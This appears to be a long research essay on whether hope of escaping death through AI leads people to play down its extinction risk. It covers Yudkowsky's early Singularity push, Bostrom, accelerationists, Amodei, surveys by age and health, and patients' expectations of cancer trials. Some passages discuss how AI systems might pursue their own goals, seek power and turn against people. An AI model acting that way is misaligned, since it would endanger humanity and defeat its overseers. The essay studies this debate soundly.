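The Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around the American magazine *Extropy*, first published in 1988, and later around an email list. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the magazine, made optimism one of the movement's principles. Members discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), copying minds into computers, and nanotechnology, by which they meant machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Some became singularitarians, people who expect the Singularity and usually want to bring it about.

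Singularitarians took the idea of a singularity from a text that already treated it as dangerous. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He asked whether anyone could avoid this and, if not, how people might survive it.

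Eliezer Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and decided to spend his life bringing about the Singularity. In November 1996, at 17, he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1996). It offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He soon developed an argument that building a superintelligence must be right, which he reconstructed a decade later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so building a superintelligence can't be wrong and that possibility can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years and need a superintelligence to do so. By this argument, if the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do.

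If life has no meaning, it makes no difference whether anyone builds a superintelligence. The choice therefore depends on whether building one would be better than not building one if life does have a meaning. Yudkowsky took for granted that it would be, because he assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would have to act on it. He says he didn't notice that he was assuming this.

By September 1998 he no longer counted on surviving. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled his earlier dreams of exploring the galaxy with "effective immortality", then wrote that even ethical superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself and the whole human race. He added that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

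This is an extreme case of accepting a risk. By the expected-value rule, someone who would still go ahead at a 90% risk must think the gain is at least nine times the loss. Yudkowsky reached that ratio partly by counting the loss as smaller. He argued that humanity would die out sooner or later anyway, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He also thought his attitude kept him honest, because no estimate of the risk could threaten his plans and he had no reason to distort one. But people also have little reason to investigate a risk when their plans don't depend on it.

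Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, disagreed with Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list that December, in remarks that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in his reply. Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would be moral just because it was intelligent, since a very clever person can know what is good and not care. He wanted its designers to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

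Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that a superintelligence with a badly worded rule to protect humans might keep people alive in misery for billions of years, so its designers should tell it to look for correct answers instead of giving it theirs. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, although people might get run over trying to slow it down.

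Bostrom still hoped for a much longer life, and he wanted to be sure that superintelligences would be kind to people and let them copy their minds into computers. Yudkowsky, who had given up any claim to survive, replied that ensuring this would be immoral, and he wanted to go faster. Bostrom was the more cautious of the two because an AI that killed him would be no use to him. Two people prove little, but in this case hoping to benefit from AI was a reason to look for the danger.

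### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky explained his own mistake in a series of essays in 2008. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia*, describes how he grew up believing that history was a long fight between scientists and people who feared science. He had some evidence for this view, and cites estimates that the FDA's slow approval process prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. He came to suspect anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits.

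In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that it could destroy humanity. He decided that he had missed something so obvious because he was "too emotionally attached to the benefits" and had flinched from the thought of extinction. This is an unusually clear first-person account of desirability bias. Yet it barely changed his plans. He still intended to build AI as fast as possible, but now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

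His plan soon had an organization behind it. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) he proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity, and in July 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute. The institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which Yudkowsky set out at length how to design an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. By then he called AI an existential risk. He still opposed slowing down, for reasons that people at AI companies would later repeat:

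- Computers get faster every year, which makes AI easier to build but does not make it easier to build safely. A delay would therefore help careless developers more than careful ones.
- If governments outlawed AI research or the public came to see it as irresponsible, the leading project would probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.
- A safe AI would help people to handle nanotechnology, but safe nanotechnology would be less help with AI.

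He also accused the cautious side of wishful thinking. In his example, one plan carries a 20% risk of extinction, while another offers a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, or about 86% overall (0.95 × 0.9). Someone who can't bear any risk of extinction may choose the second plan and overestimate its chance of complete safety. This is a fair warning, but he invented the numbers. If rushing carried the 86% risk and waiting the 20%, the example would favor waiting.

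His own hopes were as large as ever. He expected a friendly superintelligence to bring "apotheosis", including eternal life, and predicted that safety would take at most about a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI. In January 2002 he published *Singularity Fun Theory*, which considers whether eternal life would become boring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind late in 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 designs would have done if anyone had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he realized that they would have killed everyone and that he had to stop. For years he had given careful reasons for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he writes that this possibility "had never been really real to me". He had believed he might die in a car crash, and always wore his seat belt, but he had believed only in words that the future could be lost.

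Yudkowsky's case complicates the distinction between accepting a risk and lowering one's estimate of it. In 1998 he said he would accept a risk as high as 90%, which suggested that he saw the danger and was willing to face it. By his later account, he didn't believe in the danger at all. People who say they accept a risk may therefore state an accurate probability but act on a much lower one.

Yudkowsky doesn't blame hope alone. He thinks he refused to stop mostly because he couldn't bear to say that he wasn't ready to start coding, which would have cost him status among AI researchers. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says his ultimate flaw was demanding less proof for the views he liked than for the views he disliked, rather than his love of technology. That is motivated reasoning, but a hope for immortality is only one possible motive. He was also writing six years afterwards and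 warns that memory is unreliable. His emails from the 1990s confirm how much he wanted speed, but they don't show why.

Yudkowsky was already counting deaths before he changed his mind. When a fellow transhumanist died in 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "He would have seen the Singularity." The next year, in a discussion of death, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded the list that 150,000 people die every day. In 2004, two years after he changed his mind, his brother Yehuda died at 19, which gave him a new and painful reason to hurry. In an essay on this death, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Not Very Anti-Death*, Yudkowsky calculated that twenty thousand people had died while he wrote it, which would take a little over three hours at 150,000 deaths a day.

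Yudkowsky did not return to his old view, despite his grief and his wish to end death, which suggests that these motives are not enough to make someone play down the danger of AI. He had helped to found an institute to reach the Singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from one.

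Others who took the danger seriously still thought Yudkowsky was wrong to wait. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, argued that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving safety first would lose to one that didn't. Another reader answered that arriving sooner was pointless unless the plan led somewhere good. Legg and Yudkowsky could agree on how dangerous a careless project would be and still choose opposite plans, because Legg expected someone else to build the AI if he held back.

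### Why Bostrom argued for both caution and speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom ranked safety above speed, even though he estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for a hundred trillion human lives. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and any pause that people are likely to agree on would last only years or decades.

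Two years later he seemed to argue the other way. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon that stands for aging eats thousands of people every day. People have lived with it for so long that wise men praise it as natural, and officials build a railway to deliver the victims on time. When engineers kill it with a missile, the king is horrified that they could have done it years earlier and saved millions.

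Both arguments can be right, because the missile in the fable threatens only the dragon. People die every day it is delayed, and the delay makes no one safer. A superintelligence, however, might kill everyone, so delaying it could save lives if researchers used the time to make it safe. Bostrom's rule for both cases, which he called differential technological development, was to speed up the technologies that help or protect people and slow down the ones that could destroy them.

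The rule gives no clear answer if only a superintelligence can defeat aging. The answer then depends largely on whose interests count. The 10-million-year figure includes all the people who could live in the distant future. A person-affecting view considers only how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and none of them would survive a 10-million-year delay. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone with this view would care more about speed, and he returned to the question in his 2026 paper on timing.

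Even on that view, the case for speed weakens as medicine improves, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If people alive today could not otherwise live past 110, they would each lose a few decades in a catastrophe. Once other technologies offer even a modest chance of a very long life, they could lose centuries, and they should fear a catastrophe again.

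### The accelerationists

Ray Kurzweil stayed optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the Singularity would come in about 2045. Scott Aaronson disputed that date in *The Singularity Is Far*. He allowed that superintelligence and eternal life might come within a century, but thought them less likely than enthusiasts supposed. Kurzweil has a large personal stake, since he was born in 1948 and has written books about how to live long enough to live forever. But he also gave a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers of new technologies, and he has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, even as he has grown older. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He mentioned AI's benefits for medicine and said that anyone who paused might fall behind those who did not.

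The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He was appealing to the same deaths Yudkowsky had counted, but to argue against Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen had denied that AI posed much risk, so he was not arguing that cures justified accepting a large one. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own. If he is right, delaying AI causes deaths and prevents none, as in Bostrom's fable, but if he is wrong, the deaths from delay have to be weighed against those AI could cause. The manifesto's charge of murder therefore depends on his estimate of the danger, which he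 supports with much less argument than he gives for the benefits. Both hope for cures and his firm's investments in AI may have influenced him.

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Accelerationists in this sense believe that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The movement's early texts describe the growth of intelligence as favored by the laws of physics, and declare no special loyalty to biological life. Yudkowsky had written in much the same spirit in 1998. People who really don't mind whether machines replace humanity can't be ignoring the danger to save themselves, though Yudkowsky's later account gives reason to doubt that they have imagined it vividly.

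### A transhumanist's case against rushing

Some transhumanists think that despair about aging drives other transhumanists to take risks with AI. David Wood helps run the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which funds research on aging. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) says he often hears the argument that superintelligence might kill everyone, but that without it aging certainly will.

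Wood thinks this overlooks a third possibility, defeating aging with the AI and biotechnology that already exist. His foundation wants to at least double the remaining lifespan of 18-month-old mice, which normally live to about 30 months, by giving them eight treatments together. For a person of 50 who could expect to reach 80, the same result would mean living to 110. Wood expects that if the experiment worked, people would see a way to survive without superintelligence and would stop tolerating so much danger.

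This applies the removed-benefit test to a whole movement. But Wood does not separate people who accept the risk from AI in order to escape death from aging from people who feel pressure to ignore arguments about that risk. Success in extending the lives of mice should raise estimates of the risk only among people who have been ignoring the arguments. Wood has no data on either attitude, he calls his claim a hypothesis, and his article ends by asking for donations to his own foundation. The foundation's first study, which combined four treatments, did not reach its target. He also grants that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries push developers to hurry, and extending the lives of mice would not reduce those pressures.

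### If hope hides danger, why did these people worry first?

Others, such as the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, warned about intelligent machines before transhumanists did. But from the late 1990s Bostrom, Yudkowsky and people around them did much of the early work on how a superintelligence could destroy humanity, while most AI researchers ignored the subject. These transhumanists also wanted to live forever, so a simple theory that the wish for immortality blinds people to the danger can't be right.

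Transhumanists expected far more from AI than other people did, both good and bad, but hope may still have led them to underestimate the danger. Someone who thinks AI will remain a modest tool has no reason to expect either immortality or extinction from it. Suppose that, for someone who expects superintelligence, the evidence supports a 30% chance of catastrophe, but hope lowers that person's estimate to 20%. A skeptic who expects only better software might say 1%. The transhumanist's estimate would be 20 times as high as the skeptic's and still too low.

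It is therefore useful to compare people who agree about how powerful AI will become, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did in 1998. They still disagreed about the danger because they disagreed about whether intelligence brings morality with it. Yudkowsky changed sides when he changed his answer to that question, though he still hoped for a better future. This suggests that beliefs about how AI works influenced people's choice of side more than hope did. Hope could still have affected how long they took to reach their positions. Yudkowsky took about five years to change sides after he first suspected his own reasoning.

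Fear of AI may also have served transhumanists' hopes for it. If a superintelligence will bring paradise as long as someone makes it safe, then safety research is the most important work in the world, and the person who does it can look forward to living forever. *Creating Friendly AI* fits this description well. It warned of extinction, promised apotheosis and expected the safety work to be fairly quick.

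In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Such a halt could keep him from ever seeing the future he had wanted since childhood, so someone who feared AI only because it might prevent that future should be reluctant to propose one. But he could give up on AI for now without giving up on everything he hoped it would bring, because as early as December 2002 he had said that he would like to see research on making people themselves more intelligent.

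### The critique by Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the split matters less than what the two sides have in common. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism with four related movements (cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace the movements' ideals to 20th-century eugenics and argue that members are racing to build AGI because they expect it to create a utopia. In their view, people who warn about extinction and people who want to go faster both assume that AGI is worth building. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for well-defined purposes, which engineers can test, and to stop trying to build a machine that does everything.

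The institute Yudkowsky helped found ran a series of conferences called the Singularity Summit. DeepMind's founders used the 2010 event to meet Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Whatever Yudkowsky intended, his warnings helped persuade ambitious people that AGI was possible and worth money.

Critics reply that the acronym groups people who disagree about almost everything into one movement. James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh made this objection in 2023, when Torres was already using the term. They also complained that it leaves out the many transhumanists who want public health care and regulation. The label also hides the disagreement that matters most for policy. Some of the people it covers want a worldwide halt and others call a delay murder, so they can't all be intentionally serving the same race to AGI.

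The origin of a warning also doesn't settle whether it is true. Even if Yudkowsky fears extinction only because he grew up on science fiction, his arguments could still be right, and people with no connection to his circle have reached similar conclusions. Half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad, and most of them were probably not transhumanists. Still, Gebru and Torres give a reason to look more closely at an assumption that optimists and pessimists often share, that AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could also end death.

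### What a survey could add

All of this history comes from a few prolific writers, and a survey could show whether ordinary transhumanists think as they did. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, has asked its members in several surveys how likely cryonics is to work, how likely someone now alive is to reach the age of 1,000, and which disaster is most likely to kill most of humanity. A researcher could use such answers to compare members who agree on how soon AI will arrive and how powerful it will be, and check whether those who want a very long life think it less dangerous.

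Signing up for cryonics would, on its own, be a poor measure of how strongly the hope for a longer life motivates someone to discount AI risk. People who have arranged to have their bodies frozen may want to live forever as much as anyone, but if they trust the procedure, they can wait for a safe superintelligence. The people with the most reason to play down the danger would be those who want a longer life just as badly, are already old or ill, and don't believe that cryonics works.

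## Do people who hope AI will rescue them rate its dangers lower?

Many people who want AI to save them or someone they love still think it could kill everyone. In most of their published personal accounts, illness or grief made waiting feel worse but didn't visibly lower their estimate of the danger. Surveys don't show that older, sicker or poorer people worry less about AI than others do. But both kinds of evidence could easily miss people who rate the danger lower because they hope AI will save them.

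### Wanting AI just in time

In late 2023 a member of LessWrong wrote that developers should balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives as late as possible while still saving the writer and the people close to them. This is a clear case of accepted risk, because someone who thought waiting did nothing to reduce the danger would want AGI at once.

The writer had never met anyone else who said this, and people at meetups had reacted with suspicion or hostility. The writer guessed, without evidence, that others might hold the same view and hide it, perhaps even from themselves. If so, some people who argue in public that AI is safe may really believe they can't risk waiting.

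People who replied to the post also wanted to survive but disagreed about how fast to develop AI. One agreed with the writer's aim but wanted a pause, because they were confident that AGI built soon would kill everyone and were young enough to prefer a few more years of life. A doctor with a 95-year-old grandfather and a mother with chronic liver disease put the chance of catastrophe at about 30% and thought that speeding up AI would probably take away more years of life than it saved.

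The doctor's estimate had been about 70% two years earlier. The doctor attributed the drop to developers finding it easier than expected to make language models behave as intended, rather than to hope. The doctor also thought medicine had a good chance of reaching longevity escape velocity within 20 years without superhuman AI, and so had less need to believe that such AI was safe.

Another reader, who strongly agreed with the post, described feeling a pull towards a lower estimate of the danger. This reader longed to hear of a plan for making AI safe that didn't look doomed, and noticed that some plans would have looked fine to someone who was worse at finding flaws or less willing to admit them. The reader didn't think they had given in to this temptation, but people can't easily tell whether they have looked hard enough for flaws in an idea they like. Yudkowsky spent years not looking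 hard enough before he noticed the mistake.

### The cost of one more day

Another LessWrong writer's mother died of bacterial meningitis, a rare infection, within three weeks. The writer had thought about the dangers of AI for 25 years and had found it easy to say that developers should go slowly. After the mother's death, even a day's delay seemed terrible to the writer, who believed that if she had lived another 5 to 20 years, new treatments might have kept her alive for much longer.

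Yet this writer still thinks superintelligence threatens all life on Earth. The writer believes going slowly would sacrifice millions of people but protect trillions who have not been born. Grief seems to have made delay feel worse to the writer without changing their estimate of the danger.

Hope may have affected a different belief, the writer's expectation that longevity escape velocity will arrive within about two decades. This is more optimistic than the evidence on aging supports, and it makes the mother's death seem like a near miss. But the writer doesn't say whether they already held this belief before she died.

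One person who replied was 50 and in imperfect health, and expected to die around the time longevity escape velocity might arrive. A small delay could therefore be fatal for them, but they still argued for slowing AI down as much as possible.

Another reader, whose father has Parkinson's disease, would not risk the end of everything to save their father, their partner or themselves, and said that nobody has the right to make that choice for the whole world. However, this reader expects AI to kill them and their father at about the same time. On that estimate, building AI sooner wouldn't save the father, so the reader gives up little by refusing. The choice would be harder for someone who put the risk at 5% and believed that AI would otherwise cure their father.

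### Dario Amodei's father

Dario Amodei suffered a similar loss and has far more influence over how fast AI develops. His father died in 2006 after a long illness. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. At those rates, about nine in ten of the patients who died in 2006 would have survived a few years later.

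Amodei moved from physics to biology partly because of his father's death. He later turned to AI because he thought biology was too complex for humans to understand on their own. He told an interviewer that he understands how urgent AI's benefits are "better than almost anyone", and that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

He clearly feels the price of delay, but he also writes about the dangers in detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of 50 million geniuses and lists five things to worry about:

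- The AI systems might have goals of their own and turn against people.
- Terrorists or other individuals might use them to cause mass destruction, most likely with biological weapons.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth in a few hands.
- Very rapid change might cause harm that nobody has foreseen, even if the AI systems are otherwise safe.

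Amodei calls the danger of AI systems turning against people "a real risk with a measurable probability", but he rejects the claim that it is inevitable or even probable. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

His main reason for continuing to build AI is that stopping wouldn't work, because other companies would build the same systems and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democracy stopped. That argument doesn't depend on AI curing diseases, and he doesn't argue that cures justify the risk. He also supports a slight slowdown. He says democracies could gain a few years' lead by denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

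Hope could still have made him too confident that the odds are good. Nobody can check this by comparing his views before and after his father's death, because he did not work on AI until years later. He is in his early forties and can't bring his father back, so he mainly hopes to spare other families the same loss. That hope might bias him less than fear for his own life would, or he might find it harder to question because it is unselfish.

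### Ambition, money and rivalry

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning but doesn't attribute it to hope for cures. He thinks Amodei wants to press ahead mostly for glory and ambition, less for money. He points to the closing lines of Amodei's essay, about courage and victory, where he believes Amodei casts himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

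Häggström also objects to how Amodei answers the argument that a powerful AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it fail. Häggström calls this an appeal to authority and says Amodei should give readers his reasoning. The complaint is partly fair, but Amodei does give some reasoning. He says that developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models pick up many humanlike personalities and don't pursue a single fixed goal. He also accepts that one of those personalities could be dangerous.

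A grand style is weak evidence of motive, and an ambitious man can still be right about the odds. Häggström could benefit from AI too. He is 58 and accepts that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would very probably extend lives a great deal. He still finds the case for rushing abhorrent, because he thinks the race to build it could kill him before he reaches 65.

Money is hard to rule out as a motive. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) gave Anthropic's value as $61 billion in July 2025. Less than a year later, Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) put it at about 16 times as much. Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens this motive but doesn't remove it. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all.

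Giving money away doesn't reduce a person's status or influence. Big Technology reports that Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 after long disputes with its leaders, and that some people there saw his focus on safety as a way to take control of the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused him of believing that only Anthropic should build AI, a claim Amodei calls an outrageous lie. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's success will push other companies to copy its safety practices, so he can see beating his rivals as a way to make AI safer.

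The wishes for cures, wealth, status and victory over rivals all give Amodei a reason to build AI quickly and to believe he can do it safely. Since each would lead him to act the same way, nobody can tell from his behavior how much the hope for cures contributes. People who share that hope but don't run an AI company are more useful to study.

Some people who have high hopes for AI signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which Kurzweil had declined to sign. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), researchers interviewed experts who had signed it and found that all of them were hopeful about some part of AI. One imagined that AI could lead to cures for cancer, and another was excited about using it to discover drugs. But all of these experts had signed the letter, so we can't tell from the interviews how many equally hopeful people refused to sign because they thought the danger was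 small.

### Do older people worry less?

If people worried less about AI because they needed it to save them from aging, concern should fall with age. In a January 2026 survey reported in Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), Americans chose between two statements: that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives, or that it presents significant risks to their quality of life, such as lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data.

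Among people aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the statement about risks, more than in any other age group, and they were much less likely than others to choose the one about benefits. The share choosing risks was only 37% among people aged 25 to 34, then rose to 48% at 35 to 54 and 53% among those aged 70 or over. The youngest group's answers seem to fit the theory, because the young can wait longest for a cure. But the need for a cure can't explain the gap of 23 percentage points between the two youngest groups, because a 22-year-old and a 30-year-old need a cure for aging about equally.

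Research!America suggests that jobs and the environment explain the views of the youngest adults. These adults were more likely than others to say that today's children will be worse off because there will be fewer jobs, and to call climate change the country's most important health issue. Many are also looking for their first permanent job as companies begin to use AI for junior work. Part of the gap between age groups may be chance, because polls usually include few people in each group.

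Results differ in a larger survey, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 55% | +24 |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 51% | +17 |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 47% | +6 |
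| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | +16 |

In both years the oldest people were the most concerned, and in 2026 only 4% of them were more excited than concerned. Many had retired, so they had less reason than others to worry about their own jobs. They were also somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce employment.

There is little sign that older people want faster progress, though they too might be expected to. In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), between 61% and 65% of every age group said that AI was advancing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes another survey in which 79% of people aged 65 and over said so, the highest share of any age group. The two results for older people differ so much that the question wording or the choice of respondents must matter a good deal.

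Differences in familiarity with AI could hide an effect of hope when older and younger people are compared. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 61% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. Many older people may never have considered that AI could help them live longer, so that hope could not affect their judgment. Today's 70-year-olds also grew up without computers and may have distrusted new technology all their lives. A survey would need to compare older and younger people who know the same amount about what AI might do for medicine.

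### Health and income

The sickest hospital patients are the most negative about medical AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* surveyed more than 13,000 patients about AI in medicine. About 56% of those in very poor health had a negative view, compared with 7% of those in very good health.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if illness made people hopeful about AI and hope made them less critical. But only 199 patients described their health as very poor, and people who have been ill for a long time may have lost faith in medicine generally, or may fear that a machine will replace the doctor they rely on. The patients were also judging tools that hospitals might use on them soon, and someone can dislike software reading their scans and still hope that a superintelligence will cure them.

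People with low incomes might gain the most from abundance, but they also worry more about losing work. In the survey that Tech Newsday describes, 56% of Americans in households earning under $50,000 a year were worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Poorer households have less money to fall back on, so the same chance of losing a job threatens them more.

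In a May 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, with 45% calling such gains at least somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Young adults were also the most likely to tell Pew that AI would be bad for them personally. The surveys questioned different people, but they suggest that hope for shared prosperity doesn't make young adults as a group feel safe from AI.

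People in poorer countries seem more optimistic about AI. In the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog post *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, Huang, an Anthropic researcher, says Claude users in low- and middle-income countries worry less about AI and the economy than users in rich ones. Huang suggests Claude's existing users there may be unusually keen on new technology. People may also worry less about losing jobs to AI where few employers use it yet.

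### Hoping to escape work or poverty

Some people gather online because they hope AI will free them from illness, poverty or jobs they hate. No published study seems to have measured whether members of these communities think catastrophe is less likely than do people who expect equally powerful AI but need it less.

The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who use Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* found that hope and alarm usually occurred in the same person. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic asked 81,000 people what they want from AI*, people excited about emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Only 11% of all interviewees had no concerns.

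Money was an exception, in that the people who hoped AI would help them start a business were mostly not the ones who feared losing their jobs to it. Hope may have made the first group less afraid, but someone with a promising business also has less reason to fear unemployment. Neither finding shows how likely these people thought a catastrophe was, and since all of them already used Claude, probably few thought that AI should not exist.

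People who hate their work may welcome being replaced by AI, which others dread. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found that optimists tend to count freedom from work as a gain, while pessimists see a loss of identity and purpose. A warehouse worker and a surgeon could agree that AI has an 80% chance of replacing them within ten years, and only the surgeon might call this a danger. The worker hasn't underestimated the chance of losing his job, although he may be too confident that he will still have an income afterwards.

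### Whose accounts are missing

The personal accounts come from people who chose to write about a painful choice, so they leave out anyone who no longer sees a choice to make. If a sick woman's hope has lowered her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to almost nothing, she sees no conflict between her survival and everyone else's, and is unlikely to write an essay about one. The published accounts will therefore underrepresent people who have stopped believing in the risk, compared with those who accept or refuse it.

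LessWrong makes this problem worse. Its members have read a great deal about how AI could go wrong, and many admire people who put humanity's future before their own. A member who privately wants faster AI therefore has a reason to keep quiet, as the writer of the 2023 post found. On a forum where most members wanted faster AI, people might instead feel pressure to hide a preference for slower AI.

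Even honest writers can report only the effects they have noticed. The writer who lost a mother could describe feeling more urgency, because the change was sudden and painful. An estimate of AI risk that drifts from 30% to 20% over several years of illness is much harder to notice, especially for someone who never wrote down the original number.

### Asking people before and after a diagnosis

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by asking a large group about AI every year and waiting for some of them to fall ill. Pew already surveys a standing panel of Americans, and 3,488 of its members answered the questions about concern and excitement in June 2026. A similar panel could ask each person three things:

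1. How likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe in the next 30 years, if companies keep developing it at the current pace?
2. What is the highest chance of catastrophe at which you would still want them to continue?
3. When do you expect AI to produce cures for diseases that doctors can't cure today?

Each year some panel members would be diagnosed with advanced cancer, Parkinson's disease or another serious illness. Researchers would compare the change in their answers with the change among healthy members of the same age, sex and education. This would remove the effect of news about AI, which both groups would hear. A lower answer to the first question after a diagnosis would suggest that people had lowered their estimate of the danger, while a higher answer to only the second would suggest that they had become more willing to accept it.

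The panel would have to be large, because serious diagnoses are uncommon. If 1% of members received one each year, a panel of 10,000 would supply about 500 cases in five years. If people's estimates typically changed by about 20 percentage points between surveys for other reasons, researchers with 500 cases would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2.5 points caused by the diagnosis. They would lose some cases, because the sickest people would be the most likely to die or stop answering.

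A diagnosis can change a person's estimate of AI risk for reasons other than hope for a cure. A newly ill man may become depressed and expect the worst of everything, or he may read about AI in medicine and learn something that ought to change his estimate. The panel should therefore also ask how capable people expect AI to become and how likely they think nuclear war is. Hope for a cure from AI shouldn't affect his estimate of nuclear war, so if his estimates for nuclear war and AI both rose or fell by the same amount, his mood would be a better explanation than his hope.

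## How do seriously ill patients and their families weigh hope against risk?

Seriously ill patients often expect experimental treatments to help far more than they usually do, though most know the treatments can harm them. Researchers can check these hopes against the usual results, which nobody can do with predictions of an AI catastrophe.

### What patients expect from early cancer trials

A phase 1 cancer trial looks for a safe dose of a new drug, usually in people whose cancer has stopped responding to standard treatment. Some patients receive too little of the drug to help them, and others receive enough to make them very ill. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016) surveyed people at a British cancer hospital before and after their first consultation about joining such a trial. Before the consultation, 43% predicted that their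 tumors would shrink. Afterwards, 47% predicted this, and 14% expected a cure. Tumors typically respond in 4% to 20% of patients in phase 1 trials.

The patients had taken in other things the doctors told them. Half expected weekly hospital visits before the consultation, and 93% did afterwards. Most expected side effects: 77% predicted moderate ones and 7% severe ones. AusDoc's *Slim chance participants in phase 1 cancer trials will benefit* puts the rate of serious harm at 10% to 19%. For someone with a 15% chance of serious harm, a milder outcome is more likely, so these answers do not show that patients underestimated the danger.

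By the same reasoning, someone with a 15% chance of a response should predict no response, but nearly half the patients predicted one. As in the card experiments, though, people can predict the outcome they want without thinking it probable. Doctors also usually count a response only if tumors shrink by at least about 30%, while the questionnaire set no minimum.

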